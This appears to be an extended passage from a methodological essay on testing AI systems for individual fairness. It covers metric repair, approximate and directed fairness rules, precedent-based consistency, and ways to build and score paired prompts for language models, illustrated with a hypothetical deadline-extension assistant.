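The least disruptive remedy is to calculate the shortest-path limits and publish them instead. The standard Floyd–Warshall algorithm takes each case in turn and checks whether going through it shortens the distance between any other two. For 1,000 requests, this takes about a billion simple steps. No system's result changes, because a system meets the stated limits exactly when it meets the shortest-path limits. Publishing the shortest-path limits lets everyone see what the rule requires. If the office is shocked that requests 1 and 3 have a limit of 67 points, it will know that the measure is wrong.

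Gilbert and Jain (2017), in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, treat the same calculation as a way to repair distances that should form a metric. They build on a result by Brickell and colleagues, which implies that among all repairs that only lower distances, this one lowers each distance as little as possible and changes the fewest of them.

A tester who thinks 67 points is too strict for requests 1 and 3 has to raise one or both of the short distances. For Dice distance, the tester could raise the distance between requests 1 and 2 to 2/3, do the same for requests 2 and 3 instead, or raise both to 1/2. Gilbert and Jain give the example of a triangle with sides of 1, 2 and 7, which can be made to satisfy the triangle inequality by adding 4 to either short side or subtracting 4 from the long one. Adding a constant to all three sides also works.

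Gilbert and Jain prefer repairs that change as few distances as possible, since the others may be correct. Cohen-Addad, Fan and colleagues (2022) give a fast algorithm for this in *Fitting Metrics and Ultrametrics with Minimum Disagreements*. With *n* cases, the number of distances it changes is at most a constant multiple of log *n* times the minimum. Changing as few distances as possible is sensible when a few measurements are wrong, but it is a poor guide to fairness. Changing only the distance between requests 1 and 2 would let the assistant favor a second ground by 67 points when the applicant already has a hospital stay, but by 33 when the applicant already has a clean record, a difference nobody chose. Raising both distances to 1/2 changes one more number but treats the two grounds alike, and it gives the same limits as Jaccard distance. Switching to Jaccard for all requests is better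 still, because one formula then covers every pair. The drawback is weaker protection for close pairs, which may now differ by 50 points.

Gilbert and Jain cite evidence that more than 99 percent of the triangle inequalities hold in many applications. That offers a tester little reassurance, because a thousand letters give nearly 500 million inequalities, and 1 percent of those is almost five million.

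### Allowing some pairs to fail

Another response is to accept that a few pairs will break the rule. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, call a system approximately metric-fair if, for two people *x* and *x*′ drawn at random from the population:

probability that |*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)| > *d*(*x*, *x*′) + *γ* is at most *α*

Here *h*(*x*) is the probability that the system gives *x* the favorable outcome, *γ* is the extra slack allowed for each pair, and *α* is the share of pairs that may fail. Setting *γ* and *α* to 0 gives the original condition, except for pairs with zero probability of occurring.

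They relaxed the requirement of perfect fairness for two reasons. First, a system can pass on every pair in a sample and still fail on rare pairs outside it. Approximate fairness does carry over from the sample to the population, with slightly larger values of *α* and *γ*, if the sample is large enough and the developer chooses from a limited class of systems. Second, perfect fairness can be impossible to learn in practice. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task that has a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate solution, but where any fast learning method that requires perfect fairness does hardly better than guessing. A fast method that requires only approximate fairness succeeds.

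In their proof, Rothblum and Yona put each person in only one pair, because two pairs that share a person are not independent evidence. A tester who does the same with a thousand letters gets 500 independent pairs. If none of them fails, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of all pairs would fail.

Letting some pairs fail leaves individuals and small groups unprotected, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge. Suppose 5 percent of applicants cite both grounds and so have the strongest requests in the office, but the assistant wrongly refuses all of them and grants everyone else an extension. The chance that a random pair contains exactly one of these applicants is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, so a tester who lets up to 10 percent of pairs fail would pass this assistant.

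Researchers sometimes make the same trade without stating it as a fairness standard. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, divide the difference in output by the difference in input for every pair, and call a model individually fair if the 99th percentile of these ratios is at most 1. They chose the percentile over the maximum because it is more stable. But with 1,000 people, the worst 1 percent is 4,995 pairs, which is more than the 4,985 pairs that involve at least one of any given five people. A model could therefore pass no matter how it treated those five. Tolerating failures makes sense when the input distances are noisy, as long as the tester also examines the worst pairs and checks whether the same people keep appearing in them.

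### Limits with a direction

None of these remedies uses the fact that request 2 has everything in request 1 and more. A directed rule does. It limits how much better one case may do than another, with a separate limit for each direction:

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) ≤ *u*(*a*, *b*)

Here *r* is the extension rate, and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the maximum amount by which *a* may do better than *b*. Because the left side can be negative, the smaller of the two limits no longer applies in both directions.

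Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be one minus containment, as before. Request 1 has no ground that request 2 lacks, so its extension rate may not be higher than request 2's. Half of request 2's grounds are missing from request 1, so request 2's rate may be higher by at most 50 percentage points. The same limits apply with request 3 in place of request 1. An assistant with rates of 40, 80 and 60 percent for requests 1, 2 and 3 passes. One with rates of 60, 40 and 60 percent fails because request 2, the strongest, has the lowest rate. One that always extends request 2 and never the others fails because the gap of 100 points exceeds the limit of 50.

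Chains of comparisons can still make the effective limit tighter than the stated one. Request 1 can't do better than request 2, which may do better than request 3 by at most 50 points, so request 1 may do better than request 3 by at most 50, though the stated limit is 100. Here the mismatch can be removed by changing the formula to allow 50 points for each ground that *a* has and *b* lacks, counting grounds rather than taking a share of them. Any ground that *a* has and *c* lacks is either missing from *b* or present in *b* and missing from *c*, so the count from *a* to *c* is never more than the count from *a* to *b* plus the count from *b* to *c*. The stated and effective limits for the three requests are then the same. The formula can also include grounds that count against an applicant, by letting *a* do better than *b* for each adverse fact, such as a forged certificate, that *b* has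 and *a* lacks.

An assistant that refuses everyone still passes, but the tester can change this by setting a negative limit, which is possible with a directed limit and not with a distance. Setting *u*(1, 2) to −0.1 means that request 2 must be granted at least 10 percentage points more often than request 1, so the assistant fails. The tester should use such minimums sparingly. If every added ground must raise the approval rate by at least 10 points, a chain of more than ten added grounds would require a rate above 100 percent. In an office with clear grounds, one good reason may also be enough, and it would be odd to penalize the assistant for always granting both requests.

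A one-sided rule can also depend on the order of decisions. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) proposes that decisions on new people must be at least as favorable, within a bound, as past decisions on similar people. This lets an office become more generous as it learns, without revisiting past decisions. However, a mistakenly generous decision then limits how strict the office can be in similar cases, and people who applied earlier may do worse than people who applied later with the same excuse.

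### Precedent as a directed rule

Researchers in AI and law have worked on a similar rule for courts. HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, and its successor CATO model how lawyers argue by comparing a new case with past ones on their legally relevant features. CATO uses factors, which are yes-or-no facts that each favor one side. Both programs generated debates rather than verdicts. The philosopher John Horty later asked when past decisions require a court to rule a particular way. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* sets out Horty's two answers, the result model and the reason model.

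In the result model, a precedent forces the same outcome in a new case if the new case has every factor that favored the precedent's winner and no factor favoring the loser that the precedent lacked. Prakken defines the relevant differences as the winner's factors that the new case lacks and the loser's factors that it adds, and proves that an outcome is forced exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new case. A directed rule counts these same differences. If the office has extended request 1, it must extend request 2, and if it has refused request 2, it must refuse requests 1 and 3. Extending request 1 does not force either outcome for request 3.

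Prakken's example concerns trade secrets. In one precedent, the defendant got a secret by deceiving the plaintiff, who had taken measures to protect it. The plaintiff won, even though they had disclosed the secret to outsiders and the information was available elsewhere. In another precedent, the defendant bribed an employee but still won, because the secret had been disclosed and the information was available elsewhere. In a new case, the defendant bribed an employee and the plaintiff had taken protective measures, but the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret, and anyone could reverse-engineer the product. The plaintiff's case is weaker than in the first precedent, because there was no deception and the product can be reverse-engineered. The defendant's case is weaker than in the second, because the plaintiff took protective measures and the information is not available elsewhere, so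 neither precedent forces an outcome in the new case.

The reason model also uses the court's stated reason. If the office extends request 2 and gives the hospital stay as a sufficient reason, it must also extend request 1, which the result model would not require. Decisions in cases with facts on both sides also rank those facts. If the office grants an extension because of a hospital stay although the applicant ignored two reminders, it ranks the hospital stay above the ignored reminders. Under *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, later decisions must be consistent with that ranking. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* argues that courts in general build up a shared priority ordering on reasons, one case at a time, more than they make and modify rules. Horty (2025) describes the doctrine as still leaving later courts free to deal creatively with new situations.

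A tester should be more cautious about applying the reason model to an AI system, because the reason the system gives may be wrong. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that some models acknowledged two candidates were equally qualified, then chose one for "better formatting" even though the formatting was much the same.

Past decisions can also contradict each other. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which a defendant wins with a weaker case than one that lost, so the two decisions require opposite outcomes in a new case. If the deadline office had granted request 1 and refused the stronger request 2, it would have to grant a new letter citing only a hospital stay to be consistent with the first decision, and refuse it to be consistent with the second.

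van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, use this idea to test whole data sets. They count a case as consistent if no other case forces the opposite outcome. Of 5,873 defendants in the COMPAS records, with whether they reoffended as the outcome, only 8 percent were consistent. Two people caused most of the trouble: a man of 23 with 11 prior offenses who did not reoffend, and a woman of 49 with none who did. Between them they conflicted with 4,061 others. When the researchers kept only age and prior offenses, and replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule based on these, every case was consistent.

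Whether someone reoffends is not a decision, and nobody expects it to follow precedent, so the 8 percent is not a sign of unfair decisions. But a real office could get a similar figure from one mistake. If it wrongly refused a letter that cited every ground for an extension and had nothing counting against it, every extension the office had granted would count as inconsistent. The tester should therefore report the smallest number of decisions that would have to change to make the file consistent, alongside the number of cases in conflict.

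### Testing AI systems for monotonicity

A monotonicity test improves a case in one respect and checks that the result doesn't get worse. It is a directed rule with a limit of 0, and the tester doesn't have to decide how much the improvement is worth.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes such a test on bail decisions. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers made ten versions with a clearly better or worse criminal record and kept the demographic details the same. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. It did much worse at forecasting quantities that can only move one way, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. It strongly violated the expected order on 42 percent of those questions, and GPT-4 did so on 16 percent. An assistant that reads free-form letters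 has a harder task than the bail test, where the researchers thought the results were better because a few simple facts described each suspect.

Castleman and colleagues tested newer models on résumés. They started from a résumé with exactly the qualifications a job required, then removed some of these or added preferred ones. A candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and more should win, and candidates with identical relevant qualifications should tie. The table shows how often four of the models chose the stronger candidate. The two figures in each cell are for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

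| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87%, 93% | 99%, 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83%, 90% | 98%, 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82%, 88% | 98%, 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44%, 50% | 76%, 88% |

Most of the errors were ties. GPT-5 declined to choose in 90 percent of its errors, so it picked the weaker candidate in only about 0.7 percent of all pairs. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18 percent. If the rule requires only that the stronger case do at least as well, ties pass, and GPT-5 would nearly always pass. Whether ties should count as failures depends on what is at stake. If two candidates compete for one interview, a tie can leave the choice between them to chance, whereas the deadline office can grant both requests.

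A system can rank cases well and still be swayed by how they are presented. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, gave small open models artificial résumés with known differences in competence, then reworded or reformatted them without changing the facts. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78 percent of pairs, but the new presentation changed its preference in 30 percent. Some of those changes may be trivial, since a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design and a slight change in score can break a tie. Even so, a tester should check both that the system responds to real differences and that it ignores changes in presentation. In the deadline office, that means adding a ground to some letters and only rewording others.

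*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six ways of asking four language models about 210 résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected a change in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When the models compared two résumés directly, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one they chose. A tester checking a directed rule should therefore ask for a separate score for each letter, then compare the scores.

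### When grounds conflict or interact

Precedent and monotonicity tests apply only when one case is at least as strong as another in every respect. For example, one letter may come from someone who was in the hospital and is 40 days late, and another from someone who was not in the hospital and is two days late. Neither case is stronger in both respects, so an assistant can favor either one by any amount without failing.

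Pairs in which neither letter contains all the other's grounds soon outnumber the rest. Suppose the office recognizes ten grounds, and each letter has an even chance of citing each of them. The chance that one letter contains all the grounds of another is (3/4)¹⁰, or 5.6 percent. Counting both directions, only about 11 percent of pairs are comparable. A directed rule that allows some points for each difference does limit the other 89 percent, but then somebody has to decide how many points each ground is worth, which a limit of 0 made unnecessary.

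Systems can also be incoherent in ways that these tests miss. A model can follow both of Castleman and colleagues' rules without producing a coherent ranking, although they argue that a model that chooses correctly between pairs will produce one. For example, one candidate might have only a degree, another only experience and a third only a certificate. A model could prefer the degree to the experience, the experience to the certificate and the certificate to the degree without breaking either rule, because no candidate's qualifications include another's.

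Directed rules also work only if a ground helps an applicant whatever else the letter contains. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a counterexample by Prakken and Sartor: rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. In the deadline office, a hospital stay and a work trip abroad are each good excuses, but a letter that cites both for the same week is suspicious. A rule that requires the assistant to treat this letter at least as well as one citing only the hospital stay would penalize the assistant for noticing the conflict. The tester can handle known combinations by listing them as adverse facts, so that "two excuses that cannot both be true" counts against the applicant. For combinations that nobody foresaw, someone has to read the failing pairs before blaming the assistant.

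## Applying a measure to the prompts and answers of language models

Few tests of language models state an input measure. Instead, the tester's method of building pairs of prompts determines which differences are treated as irrelevant.

| How the tester builds a pair | Example | What the tester assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "I was in the hospital" and "I had a hospital stay" | Wording has no weight |
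| Changing one attribute | The same letter from a man and from a woman | The attribute has no weight |
| Finding the nearest neighbor | A letter and the letter whose embedding is closest to it | The embedding reflects the grounds for an extension |
| Mirroring | An essay for higher taxes and an essay for lower taxes | The political side has no weight, and both essays are equally easy to write well |

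The tester also has to decide what the two answers should have in common. Two wordings of one request should get the same verdict, but essays for opposing sides should reach opposite conclusions and match only in the quality of the help.

### Rewording the same question

Two wordings are alike only if both keep everything that matters to the answer. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) checked this more carefully than most in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each grading instruction, and annotators rated how closely the tasks in any two versions matched. The ratings averaged 76 out of 100. Embedding similarity averaged 0.93, while the Jaccard similarity of the words averaged only 0.38, so the versions had much the same meaning in quite different words.

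Five models then graded the same answers under all five versions. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the models graded under one version five times with almost no randomness, kappa was 0.89. Human annotators who worked from different versions reached 0.80. The models' agreement across versions was 0.24 by one of the paper's two averages and 0.40 by the other.

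Versions with more similar embeddings did not get more consistent grades. The correlation was −0.11, too weak to distinguish from zero. But all the similarities lay between 0.92 and 0.95, a range so narrow that a correlation would be hard to detect. A similarity of 0.93 therefore does not guarantee the same grade, but we can't infer from this result whether rewordings with a similarity of 0.7 would get less consistent grades.

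Some rewordings may also have changed the question slightly. One replaced whether a response was "understandable" with whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend." A grader could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second.

To look for bias, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had a language model rewrite prompts in the styles of white and Black men and women, and treated all the rewrites of a prompt as the same question. When another model predicted people's incomes from these prompts, its accuracy ranged from 60 percent for the Black female style to 75 percent for the Black male style. For open-ended prompts, they sorted the embeddings of the answers into four clusters and compared how each group's answers were spread across them. The largest gap between two groups was 0.28, on a measure that is 0 when the spreads are identical. Random variation alone will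 push the gap above 0, so a tester would need to measure the gap between two batches of answers from the same group to know whether 0.28 is large.

The styles also came from a language model, so they may reflect its stereotypes more than how people write. A rewrite can lose a fact, too. If a program turns "I was in the hospital from Monday to Thursday" into "I was really sick all week," the letter no longer gives the reason listed in the office's policy, so a different answer may be right.

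### Changing one attribute

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a tool that writes counterfactual pairs automatically. Parziale and colleagues started from 1,508 pairs of sentences about stereotypes and reduced each pair to a topic and two groups. GPT-4o mini then wrote pairs of prompts about the topic that differed only in the group. CAFFE reports a "fairness bug" when the answers to a pair of prompts are not similar enough.

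One of their examples pairs a prompt about how emotional sensitivity affects "the lived experiences of gay men" with the same prompt about straight men. The prompts differ by one word, but the question is largely about that word. A good answer to the first might therefore discuss coming out or other people's prejudice, which would be out of place in an answer to the second.

Parziale and colleagues accept that some differences between answers are appropriate, and leave the final judgment to the tester. In one of their experiments, their chosen measure flagged 8,149 pairs for a single model, which would take a tester about 136 hours to read at a minute each.

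It is easier to decide in advance which pairs should get different answers. Suppose the deadline office also accepts religious holidays as a reason, and an applicant writes that the deadline fell on Yom Kippur.

| Reason given | Jewish applicant | Christian applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline fell on Yom Kippur | Extend | No ground for an extension |
| Hospital stay | Extend | Extend |

Changing the applicant's religion should change the answer in the first row but not in the second. A tester who used only Yom Kippur letters and counted every difference as a fault would fail an assistant that followed the policy. A tester who used only hospital letters would not notice if an assistant ignored religious holidays. Using both kinds of letter shows whether religion affects the answer only where it should.

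A written policy won't always settle whether two prompts should get matching answers. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for age bias with prompts that state a person's age. Some prompts ask for advice, and career advice for someone of 60 can reasonably differ from advice for someone of 25, who has many more working years ahead. Other prompts ask the model to describe a named person's approach to teamwork, where age is a much worse reason for a different answer. Before the run, a tester can label each pair of prompts by whether the answers must match, may differ or must differ. The test can't find a fault in pairs whose answers may differ, but a person should still read some of those answers, because one that reasonably adjusts for age can also contain a stereotype.

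### Pairing each case with its nearest neighbor

Embeddings let a tester find similar pairs among real cases instead of writing them. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Metric-Fair Prompting* to improve a model's answers. They paired each of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a medical benchmark with the question whose embedding was closest. They gave both questions to Qwen3-14B at once and told it to find the decisive clinical facts and score similar questions similarly. Accuracy rose from 68 percent with single questions to 84 percent with pairs.

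The researchers report a gain in accuracy but give no score for whether similar questions got more consistent answers. Pairing may explain only part of the gain, because the paired prompts also had more detailed instructions, and when a question got conflicting answers in two different pairs, the model reviewed it again.

In a fairness test, every case has a nearest neighbor, even if nothing else in the set resembles it. The top three pairs in the paper have cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83. If those are the highest overall, most questions' nearest neighbors were not very close. A tester should set a minimum similarity and leave out cases with no neighbor above it.

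Two texts can also be close for the wrong reason. One of the top pairs is two questions about a table in a study's abstract. The first is why a standard error was larger in one group, and the second is how to find out whether some changes were statistically significant. Their embeddings are probably close because the questions share the abstract, but the right answer to one has no bearing on the right answer to the other. Letters written on the same form would cause the same problem unless the tester removed the form's words first.

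### Mirrored political prompts

A tester can check whether a model is politically even-handed by asking it for the same help on behalf of opposing sides. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99 percent on the company's own test of even-handedness. That figure comes from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, which could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or a margin of error.

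The site also ran 36 mirrored pairs of its own through Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and two models from other companies. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. Thirty-six pairs are far too few to check a figure of 99 percent, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent.

When mirrored prompts ask for essays on opposite sides of an issue, the tester has to compare how well the model helped with each one. The tester can check, for example, whether the model agreed to write each essay, how many arguments it gave, how well it supported them and how many disclaimers it added. Measuring how similar the essays are in content would penalize a model for arguing both sides properly. The tester also needs a minimum standard, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing both requests.

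Mirrored prompts may not be alike, because the evidence may favor one side. An essay arguing that vaccines cause autism cannot be as well supported as one arguing that they don't, and a model that made the two equally convincing would mislead people. Mirrored prompts work better for disputes about values or questions on which experts are divided.

A prompt can also have more than one plausible mirror image. The opposite of "abolish the income tax" could be "keep the income tax," "raise the income tax" or "tax all income above some limit at 100 percent." If the tester matches an extreme position with a moderate one, the model may add more caveats to its answer on the extreme one because it is extreme, whichever side it takes. To check for this, the tester can ask people from both sides to rate how extreme each prompt is, then keep only the pairs with similar ratings.

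Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, avoids mirrored pairs of prompts by judging a single answer. As many people as possible on each side of an issue should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who approve should be the same on both sides. Approval of 60 percent on each side is better than 40 percent on each side, while 80 percent on one side and 50 percent on the other fails because the percentages differ. The tester doesn't have to decide which prompts are alike, but does have to decide who belongs to each side. An accurate answer can also be marked down if one side dislikes the facts.

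Researchers can also compare a model's answers with the positions of political parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models did 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified more than 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral on the issue, then compared them with the positions of the parliamentary parties. The models were usually near the middle, except that Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. This design shows which positions a model tends to take, but a model could take the middle position by default and still write better speeches for one side than the other. A good result here therefore does not imply a good result on mirrored prompts.

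### How the choice of output measure changes the result

Parziale and colleagues compared three output measures on the answers to 10,858 pairs of prompts. The first was the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings. The second, latent semantic analysis (LSA), compares texts based on which words tend to occur together. The third, latent Dirichlet allocation, compares the mix of topics in each text. A pair failed if the similarity of its answers was below 0.9.

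With the same answers and cutoff, 75 percent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini failed under LSA, compared with at most 6.3 percent under BERT embeddings. Under LSA, 93 percent of the pairs failed for Llama 2 and 89 percent for Mistral 7B, while the BERT figures for both models were below 10 percent.

The researchers chose 0.9 because fairness research commonly accepts deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. But a gap of 0.1 can mean a large difference in content on one measure and a trivial one on another, so the same cutoff was much stricter under LSA.

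They then adopted LSA because it found the most fairness bugs, but they did not check whether people would judge the flagged pairs unfair. Flagging more pairs does not by itself make a measure better, since one that gave every pair a similarity of 0 would flag even more. In a later experiment with prompts about detecting toxic language, 98.7 percent of GPT-4o mini's pairs failed the test with LSA, a rate so high that the test is little use for telling a fair model from an unfair one.

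The problem remains when a language model is used as the measure. Aksoy and colleagues negated one sentence in documents of 15 to 19 sentences and had models score how similar the two versions were. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99 percent of the pairs at least 90 out of 100, while GPT-4o did so for only 16 percent. With a cutoff of 90, whether these pairs count as alike would depend largely on which model scored them.

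A judge's scores also depend on its instructions. When the researchers removed the descriptions of what different ranges of scores mean, Gemma 4's average score for negated pairs rose from 81 to 91. For all seven models they tested, though, negation lowered the average score most, changing a name lowered it less, and swapping "and" with "or" lowered it least. A judge's ranking of pairs may therefore carry over to another judge better than its cutoff does. The tester should choose a new judge's cutoff by having it score pairs whose likeness is already known.

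An embedding model that is poorly suited to the language of the texts can hide an effect. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) asked models to make decisions about situations described in Korean, ten times each, and measured how close the embeddings of the ten answers were to their average. They tested whether answers became more consistent when a model first had to separate facts, assumptions and feelings. With embedding models designed for English, the effect was only 0.05 standard deviations, because those models gave nearly all the Korean answers very high similarities. With a multilingual embedding model, the effect was 1.18 standard deviations for older language models and 3.08 for newer ones, though the similarity rose by only about 0.02.

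Lee and Park had a sensible reason to reject an embedding model that could not tell Korean texts apart. But they chose the multilingual model using a comparison that showed which models produced the effect, and choosing a measure that way can make an effect look stronger than it is. It would be safer to first check which embedding models can separate Korean texts with known differences in meaning, and then compare the two kinds of prompt.

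They also found that requiring answers in a fixed format with labeled fields falsely appeared to raise consistency by 1.88 standard deviations, because the answers all contained the same labels. Removing the labels before computing the embeddings changed the figure to −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Similar text doesn't guarantee the same decision. When Lee and Park gave newer models their own first answer as context for a second, the share of decisions that changed fell from 38.5 to 6.9 percent, but text similarity also fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.966. A tester who looked only at similarity would have concluded that the models had become less consistent.

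### Comparing answers claim by claim

Long answers can agree on most points and differ on one that matters. FiSCo, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, handles this by splitting each answer into separate claims. A language model then checks whether the other answer supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. The score is:

similarity = (supported claims + *v* × neither + *w* × contradicted) / all claims

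The counts cover the claims of both answers, and *v* and *w* are weights between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues start with both weights at 0, so the score is the share of claims that the other answer supports.

Suppose two people send the deadline office the same letter under different names, and the assistant refuses both.

| Claim | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| The office refuses the request | Yes | Yes |
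| The hospital's letter is missing | Yes | Yes |
| The applicant may send it later | Yes | Yes |
| Late forms carry a fee | Yes | No |
| The hospital's letter must arrive by Friday | No | Yes |
| The applicant may appeal | No | Yes |
| The help desk can answer questions | No | Yes |

Reply B supports 3 of the 4 claims in reply A, and reply A supports 3 of the 6 claims in reply B. The similarity is (3 + 3) / (4 + 6) = 0.6. When the supported claims match one to one, as they do here, this equals the Dice similarity.

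The score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which applicant got more information, but the two separate fractions do. Reply B covers 0.75 of reply A, but reply A covers only 0.5 of reply B, so reply B contains more claims that the other lacks. These fractions are containment scores, with claims as the features. If, over many pairs, replies to men cover most of the claims in replies to women but not the reverse, the assistant is telling men more. Someone still has to read the extra claims, because the right to appeal matters much more to an applicant than the existence of a help desk.

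Setting both weights to 0 gives a claim that the other reply doesn't address the same score as one it contradicts. Suppose reply A had told the applicant that no appeal was possible, instead of making the claim about the fee. Reply A would then contradict reply B on an important point, but the similarity would still be 0.6. If claims that the other reply neither supports nor contradicts earn half credit, and contradicted claims still earn none, the original pair scores (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.8 and the contradictory pair scores (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.7.

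Xu and colleagues compared their score with human judgments of which of two long answers was closer to a third. Their score agreed with the annotators on 80 percent of 383 comparisons, and the best other measure agreed on 77 percent. But their method takes more computation, and it depends on a language model to split and check claims reliably. As described earlier, Gemma had difficulty extracting the same statements from the same document twice, which is a reason to test the claim checker on identical answers first.

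### Separating bias from variation between runs

A similarity of 0.6 looks low, but two replies to the same applicant might be no more alike. FiSCo therefore compares similarity between groups with similarity within them. In the deadline office, a tester could send one letter under ten men's names and ten women's names. The 20 replies form 100 pairs of a man's reply with a woman's, and 90 pairs within the same group. Xu and colleagues compare the two averages with Welch's *t*-test:

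*t* = (average between groups − average within groups) / √(*s*₁²/*N*₁ + *s*₂²/*N*₂)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the similarities between and within groups, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of pairs. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.15, and similarity averages 0.60 between groups and 0.62 within them. Then *t* is about −0.9, which could easily happen by chance. If the average between groups were 0.55, *t* would be about −3.2, and a tester would have some reason to suspect that names affect the replies.

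The test is less strict than it appears because it treats the 190 pairs as independent evidence, when they come from only 20 replies and one strange reply affects 19 pairs. A safer method is to shuffle the 20 replies between the two groups many times and count how often the gap between the shuffled groups is at least as large as the real one.

Xu and colleagues tested how often FiSCo correctly identified whether two sets of answers came from different kinds of people. It was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the next best method. But the people differed in more than the attribute of interest. In an example about gender and career planning, the woman was a recent graduate with excellent grades and the man was middle-aged with more than ten years of experience. They needed different advice, so the experiment shows how well FiSCo detects differences, but not whether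 those differences are unfair.

They also applied it to nine language models, using prompts that varied the gender, race or age of the person described. The share of prompts with a significant difference ranged from 5 percent, for Claude 3 Sonnet on gender, to 37 percent, for Mistral 7B on race. Since the test is set to allow false positives about 5 percent of the time, the lowest figure is not evidence of bias.

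Random variation can be as large as the effect a tester is looking for. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical grading instructions at a temperature of 0.7, which makes models' answers more random, they got an agreement of 0.39. That is about the same as their higher figure for reworded instructions with almost no randomness. A tester who reworded prompts at that temperature without repeating any could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

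The tester also has to calculate the two figures in the same way. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times each. They also worded each question in five ways and ran each version 30 times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of GPT-5's answers was 0.932 when the question stayed the same and 0.962 across versions. Taken literally, these figures would mean that rewording the question made the answers more alike.

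The likely reason is averaging, which the researchers mention as a limitation. They compared single answers to identical questions, but when comparing versions they first averaged the embeddings of each version's 30 answers, which cancels out most of the random variation. We can estimate how averaging would have changed the first figure. A score of 0.932 on their scale is an ordinary cosine of 0.864. If single answers to one question have that average cosine, the averages of two separate batches of 30 answers should have a cosine of about 0.995, or 0.997 on their scale. The score of 0.962 across versions is lower than that, which suggests that the way of asking did change GPT-5's answers.

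### A test procedure

The following steps combine these lessons. Each one guards against a particular false result.

1. Name the respects. Before seeing any answers, write down which facts should affect the decision, which facts should not, and which pairs should get the same answer. If the tester skips this step, every failing pair leads to an argument about whether the two letters were really alike.

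2. Build pairs in both directions. To test for gender bias, change some women's letters into men's and some men's letters into women's. Edited letters can read awkwardly, and an assistant might extend them less often for that reason. Suppose editing costs a letter 5 percentage points. A tester who started only with women's letters would find men 5 points worse off, and one who started only with men's letters would find women 5 points worse off. If the step is missing, the apparent bias reverses when someone repeats the test from the other side.

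3. Add near-miss pairs that should get different answers, such as "I was in the hospital" and "I was not in the hospital." Without them, an assistant that refuses everybody gets a perfect score. So does any assistant if the output measure can't detect differences, as with the English embeddings on Korean text. A suspiciously high pass rate for every system is the usual sign.

4. Measure variation on identical inputs. If an assistant extends request 1 in 70 percent of runs, two single runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester who runs each letter once and has no baseline could report that as bias. The sign of this mistake is a high failure rate for every attribute, including ones that nobody would expect to matter, such as the font.

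5. Repeat the test with a second measure of a different kind. Whether two verdicts match and how many claims two replies share make a good combination. Two embedding models are a weaker choice because they can share the same blind spots, though even they may disagree. When Dalla Pria and colleagues scored the same answers with four embedding models, a statistic for agreement between the models ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. A missing second measure doesn't show in the results at all, because a single failure rate looks equally solid whether another measure would give 75 percent or 6.

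6. Report where the two measures disagree. If the tester publishes only an average, readers can't tell whether applicants got different verdicts or the same verdict with different advice.

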